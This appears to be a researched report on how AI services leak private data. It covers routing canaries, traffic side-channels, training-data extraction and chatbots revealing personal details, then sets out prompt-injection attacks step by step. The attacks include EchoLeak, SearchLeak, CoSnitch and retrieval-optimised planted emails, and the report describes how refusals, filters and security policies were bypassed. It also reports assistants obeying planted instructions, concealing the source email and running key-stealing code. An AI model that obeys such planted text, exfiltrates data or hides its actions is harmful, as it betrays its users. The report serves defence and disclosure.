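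Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing customers' data in China. It has since stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who used three of its models to treat any secrets they sent as exposed. OpenRouter withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which its suppliers offer particular models), in some cases as a precaution. It also plans to use canaries permanently to test where its suppliers send requests. OpenRouter says it found no breach of its own systems.

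### What the canaries can prove

When someone uses a canary, that is strong evidence that the prompt was exposed. An unused canary is only weak evidence that the prompt stayed private, because a company could store every prompt, let its staff read them or train a model on them without opening a link or trying a password. The rates for MiniMax are therefore minimums, since they count only the prompts from which someone opened a link.

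The experiment also cannot show what share of all AI traffic leaks, because Dragos chose the routes, which may not have matched the ones customers use. Even in a sample of two million prompts, a single faulty company can account for thousands of leaks if the researchers send it thousands of prompts.

The published findings concern hosting companies, resellers and requests that intermediaries forwarded to MiniMax. They do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic, for instance, leaks prompts that customers send to it directly. Moore still recommends going directly to a major provider for anyone who cannot afford to run a model on their own machines. Whatever the canaries show, having fewer companies in the chain means that fewer people can read the text, and the customer has only one set of promises to check.

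Developers who need a router can choose the hosting company instead of accepting the default, and can plant their own canaries. Software that removes passwords and keys before a prompt leaves the app would have protected many of the secrets in this experiment, but Network Security Magazine notes that it misses sensitive text that doesn't look like a key. It would not remove a description of an illness or a planned merger.

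### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer can learn the topic of a conversation even if every company that handles it is honest. Encryption hides the words of a message but does little to hide its length or timing. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model has written it. The pieces travel in packets, the small units into which networks divide data, so an observer sees a sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets.

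*Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes earlier research in which Weiss and colleagues tried to reconstruct answers from the lengths of individual tokens. If a provider sends one token at a time, the size of each packet reveals the length of a word or part of a word. In other earlier research, Carlini and Nasr used timing. Some systems produce predictable text faster than unusual text, so an observer can infer something about an answer's content from its speed.

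The Microsoft researchers tried to identify only the topic of a prompt. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent them to chatbots along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to distinguish the two groups by packet size and timing. The method also worked on services that send several tokens together, which hides the length of each token.

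The attacker only observes and never contacts the user or the chatbot. Microsoft said the attacker could be a government-controlled internet provider, someone on the same local network or someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. The attacker would need to have trained a classifier in advance to detect the topic they were looking for.

The researchers tested 28 models. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports a success rate above 98% for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This figure combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags), so it does not mean that an observer would correctly identify 98 of every 100 users.

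Real surveillance is also harder than the basic test because almost nobody is discussing the chosen topic. If about one conversation in 10,000 concerns money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for each real case, so the observer would learn very little from an alert.

*Whisper Leak* therefore also estimates how the attack would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many models, the classifier could be set strictly enough to produce no false positives and still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations. Repeated conversations would make detection more likely. If the classifier caught 10% of target conversations and its misses were independent, someone who raised the topic in ten conversations would have about a 65% chance of being flagged at least once.

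These results come from a controlled test of one topic. Real users ask follow-up questions, upload files and switch between subjects, which may make the patterns harder to recognise. But a longer conversation gives the observer more data, so the attack could be easier or harder in practice.

The researchers tested three countermeasures. Random padding adds meaningless text of varying length to each piece, so the observer can infer less from a packet's size. Batching sends several tokens at once, so the observer gets fewer measurements. Injection adds dummy packets to disrupt both sizes and timing. All three made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely, and each uses more data or slows the response.

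OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Microsoft tested the change on its own Azure service and judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk there, but padding does not remove the timing pattern. Users can avoid the problem by turning off streaming where the service allows it, since an observer then sees little more than the total length of the answer and the time it took.

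## Private facts and hidden instructions a model can be made to reveal

People who cannot reach a company's servers or intercept its traffic can still question its chatbot. Private information in the chatbot's answers may come from the model's parameters, from a web page the chatbot has just looked up, or from instructions and files that the operator placed in the context. The source matters to anyone who wants the information removed, because deleting a web page or file does not change a model already trained on it.

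### How training leaves exact text in a model

During training, a program shows the model a passage, checks the probability the model gave the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. General patterns are enough to predict many tokens, such as "time" after "once upon a". No pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number, so the prediction can improve only if the parameters store those digits. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues note in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model would do best at the training task by memorising what follows every passage.

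Language models memorise only a small part of their training data. They are more likely to memorise repeated passages, because each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction. Models with more parameters can also memorise more passages.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's parameters hold a text in some form, from extraction, where the model writes the text out. A model may hold text that nobody has found a way to extract.

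*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of extractable text. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token text p in the training data, and the model produces s when given p and always choosing the most likely next token.

Suppose one web page in the training data contains the sentence "For boat repairs ring Marta Quill on 555 0142", and count each word or group of digits as one token. The string s is "555 0142". If the model continues "ring Marta Quill on" with "555 0142", the number is extractable with four tokens of context. Given only the word "on", the model would probably continue with "the", so the number is not extractable with one token of context. If the model answered "555 0199", it would have made up a number, although the user might not be able to tell.

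A model can produce a short string by luck, so researchers normally require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before treating text as memorized. A model with a 90% chance of choosing each correct token would reproduce a particular 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Contact details are usually much shorter, so researchers also have to check whether the details appear in the training data or on the web.

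Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured how a model's size affects the share of its training data that can be extracted. They used GPT-Neo, a family of models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. Its training data is public, so they could give each model the start of a passage and check whether the next 50 tokens it produced matched the original. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages they could extract by 19 percentage points. They deliberately chose many repeated passages, so the shares are much higher than they would be for the training data as a whole.

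Better guessing explains only a small part of the larger models' advantage. The researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with different training data, and it completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The largest model also completed more passages when given longer prompts, 33% after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so someone who already has most of a document can extract more of it.

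*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews later research and restates the findings on size and repetition. It also describes evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text.

### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an outsider could extract personal details from GPT-2 without knowing what its training data contained. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text, some without a prompt and some prompted with a few words from the web, then looked for text that GPT-2 predicted unusually well. One method compared how well GPT-2 predicted a text with how much a file-compression program could shorten it. Such a program can shorten repetitive text but not a random code, so if GPT-2 predicted a random code well, the code was probably in its training data.

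The researchers picked 1,800 suspicious samples, searched for them online and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details. One included a person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number.

Some strings came from a single document, often one that repeated them. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every tested web address that appeared at least 33 times in one such document, while the smallest version reproduced none. GPT-2 also combined memorized details incorrectly. One output attributed a real murder to a victim of an unrelated shooting.

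The study exposed no secrets, because all the training data came from the public web. But it showed that, contrary to common belief, a model can memorise individual examples even when it is trained on a huge collection with only a few passes over each document.

ChatGPT at first appeared much safer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave it random snippets to continue, and only 0.02% of the tokens in its answers belonged to passages they could find in a large collection of web text. Then they asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it often began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied exactly from its training data.

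The researchers spent $200 on such prompts and extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained details that also appeared in their web collection. This rate applies to the outputs of the attack, not to ordinary answers.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to answer like an assistant, which hid the memorised text without removing it. Even when Nasr and colleagues gave it the true beginnings of passages they had already extracted, ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A privacy check that used only such prompts would have missed nearly all of those passages. The repeated-word attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing the attack.

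### Tests of newer models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so they sent many versions of the request with altered spelling and word order until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

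The following results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | About $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it.

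The safeguards worked unevenly. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer when a filter detected copied text, but the researchers got past the filter by changing the settings and the wording. They avoided Claude's refusals by asking for shorter pieces. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, although it sometimes accepted the same request later. The companies learned of the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some systems three months later.

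Newer models have since replaced all four, and Ahmed and colleagues tested books rather than personal data. A famous novel has many copies online, while a private person's address may appear on only one page. The study shows that commercial models can store very long passages and that their safeguards can fail, but not how many people's details someone could extract.

Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that extra training on one author's books could make models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book that was not part of that training. Cooper, who also co-led the study of the four commercial models, disputes the figure because the paper counted matches as short as five words and pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries, which could have given away some of the wording. The objection is convincing, since a fluent writer with a summary would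 also produce many of the same five-word phrases. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine and that extra training can expose memorised text.

Training data can also include working passwords. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* reports that the company Truffle Security found more than 12,000 access keys and other secrets in public training datasets, many of them still active. Their presence in the data does not prove that any model memorised them, but their owners should still replace them because anyone can download the datasets.

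Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and personal details before training, though both methods miss some. Training with differential privacy puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any single example can affect the model, but it usually makes the model less accurate and does not protect text that appears in many documents. Refusals and output filters are easier to add after training, but they leave the memorised text in the parameters.

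### Phone numbers and home addresses

A chatbot that can search the web can give out a phone number it hasn't memorised. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article covered continuing research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, and two collaborators into how chatbots can be used to find personal information. In one case Guo reported, a software developer in Israel received customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

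The article prompted Gizmodo journalist Matt Novak to ask five chatbots for his own phone number (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak, 2026). ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years and a former home address. Both appeared in a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016, which ChatGPT seems to have found through a web search. When he asked for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

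Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his number. Claude still refused when he said he used to have the number but had forgotten it, and Grok refused when he called it a matter of life and death. But Perplexity gave his username on Signal, an encrypted messenger, and Gemini identified him when he asked whose number it was that he had typed in, one he gives out freely.

Novak tested one name, so his results don't establish which chatbot is safest. Grok did much worse in a test that the technology site Futurism published in December 2025. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) reports that Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. xAI may have changed Grok between the two tests, or Grok may be less likely to reveal phone numbers than addresses.

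A chatbot can also give someone's personal phone number to strangers. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported in November 2026 that both chatbots had given a Spanish engineer's number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses. He received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. The chatbots could have taken the number from a faulty web page or generated a wrong number that happened to be his.

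A user can test whether a chatbot has memorised a number by asking again in a new conversation with web search and saved memories switched off. If the chatbot still gives the correct number, it has probably memorised it, although a short number could be a lucky guess. A person whose details came from a search can ask the website to remove them. Memorised details are harder to remove because the model has no separate entry for them that the developer could delete.

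It is debatable whether repeating a public phone number breaches privacy. Novak points out that phone books once listed nearly everyone's number and address. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues argue that context matters, because people who publish their details for one purpose have not agreed to every other use. A patient searcher could have found Novak's PDF without ChatGPT, but a chatbot saves a stalker the search and can connect details from several pages that reveal little separately.

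### System prompts and uploaded files

A model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is in the context, where only labels or special markers separate it from other text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) explains that the model still processes everything as text, so these boundaries can fail. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they hide instructions in emails or web pages.

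Language models can copy text from their context much more easily than they can recall training data, since they can usually repeat a sentence on request. An operator may tell the model to keep its instructions secret, but this only makes a refusal more likely. A filter that looks for the exact wording of the instructions won't catch a translation or a summary.

In February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its instructions. They included its internal code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. A chatbot can invent plausible instructions, so the printed text alone doesn't prove what the real ones are. The text is more likely to be real if the chatbot repeats the same long passage in several new conversations, but only the operator can confirm it.

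Uploaded files can leak in a similar way. OpenAI lets customers create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents. SC Media reports that researchers got some custom GPTs to disclose their system prompts and uploaded documents with carefully worded requests. SC Media does not name the GPTs or give a success rate, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

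The researchers did not need to break into any storage, because the passages that a custom GPT retrieves from a document enter its context, and the user can ask to see them. By asking further questions, the user may obtain most of the file. A company that gives its customer-service chatbot both a public price list and an internal manual should therefore assume that customers can read both. It is safest to upload only documents that every user is allowed to see.

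### How much a leaked prompt matters

Many system prompts contain little more than the date, the desired tone and some formatting rules, and revealing them does almost no harm. Disclosure can even help users, who may learn that the operator has told the chatbot to avoid a subject or favour a political view. It does more harm to someone who sells a custom chatbot, because a competitor can copy the instructions.

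A leaked prompt can also help an attacker. It may list the tools the chatbot can use and give the exact wording of its restrictions, so the attacker can write requests that avoid them. Companies may be slow to fix the weaknesses an attacker finds. According to a 2024 report by the security-testing company Cobalt, cited by SC Media, companies had fixed only 21% of the flaws found in generative AI, compared with 76% of those in the interfaces that connect programs.

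The damage from a leaked system prompt depends mostly on what the operator put in it. Suppose a shop's prompt contains a staff password for approving refunds and a rule that the chatbot may discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. Anyone who extracts the prompt gets the password. The rule about orders is weak even if the prompt stays secret, because a customer might convince the chatbot that they are someone else.

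The shop could instead keep the password in the application that runs the chatbot's tools. The application would check who had logged in before retrieving an order and check every refund against the shop's rules before approving it. The model would never receive the password or another customer's order, so no question could make it reveal them. Someone who extracted the prompt would learn that a refund tool existed but would still have to get past the application's checks.

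## Messages and links that make an assistant send data out

An attacker can steal private data through an assistant without talking to it, by planting an instruction in an email or web page that the assistant later reads. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, can lead to theft if the assistant can also access the user's private files and send data out.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

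Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, asks the reader to look up a password. A person would know that the employee did not make that request. The model, however, receives the employee's request and the emails as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in how it calculates the next token forces it to treat the stranger's email only as text to summarise. Training can make the model less likely to act on the stranger's request but does not rule it out.

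The software developer Simon Willison says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form that asks for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands to the database separately from what users type. A language model has no separate channel for data, so programmers cannot use the same fix against prompt injection.

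Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, date the first prompt injections to September 2022. In those attacks, users typed the instructions themselves to make a chatbot misbehave. Indirect injection followed in 2023. It makes the user the victim by planting instructions in material the assistant retrieves, and one planted document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it. The instructions can also be inside an image or a sound recording, if the model accepts those.

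Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though the two are often confused. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. An injected instruction may not need a jailbreak, because searching a mailbox and adding a picture to an answer are ordinary tasks that an assistant would do if its user asked.

### The three conditions for a theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can write, and can send information out.

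Leaks can be hard to spot, because any request for a web address can carry data. Suppose an assistant finds the door code 4471 in an email, and its answer tells the browser to load a picture from the attacker's website at an address ending in 4471. When the browser requests the picture, the attacker's server records the address, including the code, even if the picture doesn't exist. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click on it.

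Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. An assistant without access to mail, files or memories may still follow a planted instruction and give a misleading answer, but it has no secrets to pass on. An assistant that reads only what its user writes never receives the instruction. If neither the assistant nor the app that displays its answers can send data to an attacker, only the user will see any secret that appears in an answer.

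Email meets two of the conditions, because an inbox holds private messages and accepts text from anyone. Willison notes that companies have usually fixed reported flaws by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. These fixes do not protect users who connect tools from several companies, since one tool may read private data and another may be able to send it elsewhere.

Researchers have shown how all three conditions came together in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft has fixed these four flaws:

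| Flaw | How the instruction arrived | How the data could leave | What the user had to do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | In an email | In the address of an image | Ask Copilot a question that led it to the email | May 2025 |
| Email summaries | In an email | In the address of a link | Ask for a summary and click the link | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | In a link | In the address of an image | Click the link | By 4 June 2026 |
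| CoSnitch | In a link | In the address of a web page that Copilot fetched | Click the link | August 2026 |

### From Slack to EchoLeak

Willison lists more than a dozen cases of this problem before Copilot's, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack in August 2024. Slack's assistant uses a company's messages to answer questions, so it works with private conversations and with text written by many different people. Willison explains that data can leak even through a link that the user has to click.

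In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which began with an email to an employee. The researchers worded the email's instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions let the email through.

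Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked it a question. The researchers made the email very long, divided it into sections on common workplace subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot's search could then match many different questions to one of the sections.

Once the email was in Copilot's context, the instructions told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it in the address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. Microsoft's content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load material, did not include the attacker's site, so the browser would have blocked a direct request. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request, so the browser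 contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have had trouble working out what happened. According to Ravia, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

A "zero-click" attack can still depend on something the employee does. Fortune (2025) reported that Copilot scans email in the background and would follow the instructions when it read the message, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the email only after the employee asks a question. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, likewise assume that the employee sometimes uses Copilot for normal work. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything in the answer, so advice about suspicious links would not have helped.

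### SearchLeak, step by step

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an attack that begins with a link instead of an email. It identifies three weaknesses in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which finds information in a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis published the details on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the problem.

Many search pages accept search terms in a link, so anyone who opens the link sees the results immediately. Copilot's search page did this too, but it passed the terms to a language model, which could follow instructions in them. An attacker could therefore put a request in a link to Microsoft's real website and send it to an employee. If the employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the request with the employee's permissions.

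In Varonis's demonstration, the link contained a request for Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Unlike in EchoLeak, Copilot treated the words in the link as the user's own request, so even a model that could perfectly separate a user's instructions from other text would have followed them.

On its own, this weakness would only have made Copilot run an unwanted search. The employee would have seen some of their own emails, and the attacker would have learned nothing.

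**Copilot's safeguard ran too late.** Microsoft knew that an answer could contain HTML, the code that tells a browser how to build a page and which images to load, so Copilot wrapped each finished answer to make the browser display any HTML as plain text. But Copilot also streamed the answer while the model was still writing it, and the browser treated the streamed HTML as real code. As soon as an image appeared in the answer, the browser requested it, before Copilot had wrapped the answer. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

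This timing error would have been of little use to an outsider who could not control what Copilot wrote. Even with the link, the content security policy would have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's website.

The policy allowed the browser to load images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that finds pictures similar to one on the web, and it fetches that picture from whatever address the user supplies. The address in Copilot's answer led to this feature and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the email's title in it. The browser contacted Bing, as the policy permitted, and Bing's computers then contacted the attacker's server, which the policy didn't prevent because it applied only to the browser.

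The Bing feature is meant to fetch a picture from an address, and anyone could use it. It became dangerous only when the address contained someone else's private data.

Varonis says the attack could reach anything the employee could find through Copilot, including calendar entries, meeting notes and files such as salary lists. Its example extracts only an email's subject line, but some services put one-time login codes there. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes often remain valid for several minutes. Security software that checks where a link leads would probably have allowed this one, because it led to Microsoft.

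### How severe was SearchLeak?

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates the flaw "Critical" on Microsoft's own scale but gives it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard.

Press reports gave different severity scores for the flaw. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue of software flaws, scored it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* explained that the NVD had assumed the attack required no action from the user. The Next Web checked the NVD entry and found 6.5 there as well, so the NVD may have changed its score between the reports. TechRadar said that Microsoft had rated the flaw 10 out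 of 10, but Microsoft's record contradicts this.

The difference between 6.5 and 7.5 comes entirely from whether the victim has to click. For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds a score for the possible damage to a score for the ease of attack, then rounds up to one decimal place. SearchLeak could expose a lot of confidential data, but Microsoft did not count any ability to change data or shut down the service, so the damage score is about 3.6. The ease-of-attack score is about 2.8 if the victim has to click and about 3.9 if not, which gives totals of 6.5 and 7.5 after rounding up.

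Microsoft's score fits better because Varonis itself describes an attack that needs a click. However, the score does not reflect how easily an attacker could get that click by linking to a genuine Microsoft page. Companies normally use these scores to decide which software to update first, but customers had nothing to install because Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak on its own servers.

### CoSnitch and altered memories

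On 18 August 2026, Microsoft fixed another one-click flaw that Varonis had found, this time in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot could already fill in a prompt, but the user had to press Enter to run it. An undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the prompt immediately.

The researchers learned about the setting by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically, then asking follow-up questions about each reason in its answers. One response eventually included the setting's name, in an explanation that Microsoft had disabled it. The setting did exist, and it still worked when the researchers tried it.

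The prompt could make Copilot search services that the user had connected to it, such as Gmail and Google Drive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The prompt then made Copilot put the data in a web address and summarise the page there. When Copilot requested the page, it sent the data to the researchers' server. Unlike SearchLeak, this method did not depend on an image or on Bing.

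Varonis also found that a web page could alter Copilot's memory. When a user asked for a summary of a page with hidden instructions, Copilot could save text from those instructions as a memory and then return a normal-looking summary. The memory affected later conversations until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed the account's password. Such an attack can harm the user even if no data leaves. In one example, the researchers used a false memory to make Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless.

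Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. The United Nations University (UNU) reports CoSnitch's severity score as 8.8. Varonis had also reported Reprompt, an earlier one-click flaw in Copilot Personal that Microsoft fixed in January 2026. Like Reprompt, SearchLeak put a prompt in a link. The researchers were surprised that this worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have stronger protection.

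### Email summaries and Copilot Cowork

The same planted text can have different effects depending on which Copilot tool summarises the email. Permiso's *Co-Pilot, Disengage Autophish* describes how the security company added instructions to the end of an email, then summarised it with the Summarize button in Outlook, Copilot's chat panel in Outlook and Copilot in Teams. The Outlook tools often, but not always, refused or ignored the instructions. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to follow them.

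Permiso made Copilot add a false security alert with a link to an otherwise normal summary. People who would distrust such an alert in a stranger's email may believe it when it appears in Copilot's panel. In some tests, Copilot also looked up the user's recent Teams messages and put information from them in the link's address, so a click would have sent that information to the attacker. Permiso does not say how many attempts it made or how many succeeded, so its comparison of the three tools is only rough. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 11 March 2026.

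Another possible safeguard is to ask the user for approval before the assistant sends anything. Copilot Cowork, a version of Copilot that carries out longer tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account, normally asks before it takes sensitive actions such as sending an email. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that this check did not cover every route out for data. In all five trials, a planted instruction led to the exposure of the test user's files through an action that did not require the user's approval.

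The instruction took up five lines of an 81-line file that the user had added to give Cowork a new skill. Five trials are too few to establish a precise success rate, but they show that the attack was not a fluke. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models the researchers used, which exposed more documents because it searched more thoroughly.

PromptArmor presents this as a risk in the product's design, not as a single bug, and does not report a fix. It recommends limiting which files each user can open, since Cowork works with the user's permissions. Scheduled tasks need particular care because nobody is watching when they run.

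### Whether an assistant finds the planted text

An instruction in an email can affect an assistant only if the assistant retrieves that email from a mailbox that may hold thousands of others. Many laboratory tests skip retrieval by putting the instruction directly into the assistant's context. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 11 public document collections of up to 8.8 million items each.

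The researchers studied a common search method that uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Texts about similar subjects get similar vectors. The search compares the question's vector u with each document's vector v using their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|). This score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. In the experiments, the search returned the five highest-scoring documents, so a planted text had to score at least as high as the fifth-best genuine document.

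An ordinary planted instruction never reached the top five in any of the 11 collections. It was unrelated to the user's question, so genuine documents always scored higher. Repeating the question at the start of the planted text helped on some collections but was unreliable on others.

The researchers then had a program search for a short string of words to put in front of the instruction. The program tried thousands of random strings, measured how close each brought the planted text to the question, and used the best fifth to guide the next round. After 30 rounds, a string of about ten tokens was enough to get the text retrieved almost every time in most of the collections. Finding a string cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. The method worked on all eight embedding models the researchers tested on one of the collections.

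The attack was harder when the collection already contained good answers. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. The size of the collection made no clear difference.

Aim Security did not use this kind of optimisation for EchoLeak, but its email had sections on subjects that employees often ask about. These probably brought the email closer to their questions, which would explain why Copilot retrieved it despite the finding that ordinary planted text is never retrieved. Ravia says Copilot retrieved the email for various topics but gives no success rate. SearchLeak did not need planted text to be retrieved, because the link delivered the instruction directly.

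### From retrieval to theft

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. They used a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse, and wrote ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask. For each question, they added one malicious email designed to make the assistant run a program that would steal SSH keys, which are files that let someone log in to other computers.

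They ran the test with one AI agent that had all the tools, and again with a group of agents that divided the work. The table gives the range for the two optimised versions of the email:

| Model | Success with one agent | Success with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2–4% | 72–80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22–26% | 36–42% |

GPT-4o nearly always refused to run the program when it worked alone. The researchers suggest that dividing the work among agents removed the warning signs. The agent that ran programs got its code from another agent, which it trusted, and did not receive the email or the user's question. A model that behaves safely by itself may therefore be unsafe as part of a larger system.

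The type of request also mattered. Working alone, GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92–98% of attempts, probably because sending email, unlike running an unknown program, is a routine task.

These figures apply to an attacker who can predict the user's question and knows which embedding model the assistant uses. A string optimised for one model sometimes worked poorly on another, and in one case the success rate fell to 10%. The researchers did not test systems that combine several search methods or use a second program to re-rank the results. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table, so the percentages are not a guide to current assistants.

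Yang and colleagues tested ChatGPT without access to its model or system prompt. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained instructions for a different task. Fake completion, which uses text suggesting that ChatGPT has already finished the summary, worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). Their new method, exemplification, presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example, and the attacker's task as the next thing to do. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%) on a chatbot based on ChatGPT 5.3.

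The 72% covers only the first step, in which ChatGPT abandons the user's task. To steal data, the attacker also had to overcome ChatGPT's refusal to leak personal information and to make it open a web address containing that information. The researchers demonstrated the whole sequence on ChatGPT 5.2 with an invented birthday. Their server logs recorded ChatGPT opening the first page, then a page of further instructions, then an address with the birthday in it, within five seconds. They give no success rate for the full sequence, but it must be lower than 72% unless the later steps always work.

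The attacker in this study also had to guess how the user would word the request. All the prompts were in Korean, and small changes in tone affected the results, so the rate could be quite different for another language or task.

### Demonstrations and thefts from real users

In all these cases, researchers attacked their own test accounts or used public or invented data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but they mean that it worked on a commercial product. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers, and it marked SearchLeak as not exploited. Varonis has seen no evidence of attacks using CoSnitch.

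Such statements are weaker evidence than they may appear. When an assistant fetches a web address that contains stolen data, the request looks much like any other, and the victim sees at most a strange answer or a missing picture. As with the open databases, the best evidence would be in logs that outsiders cannot see.

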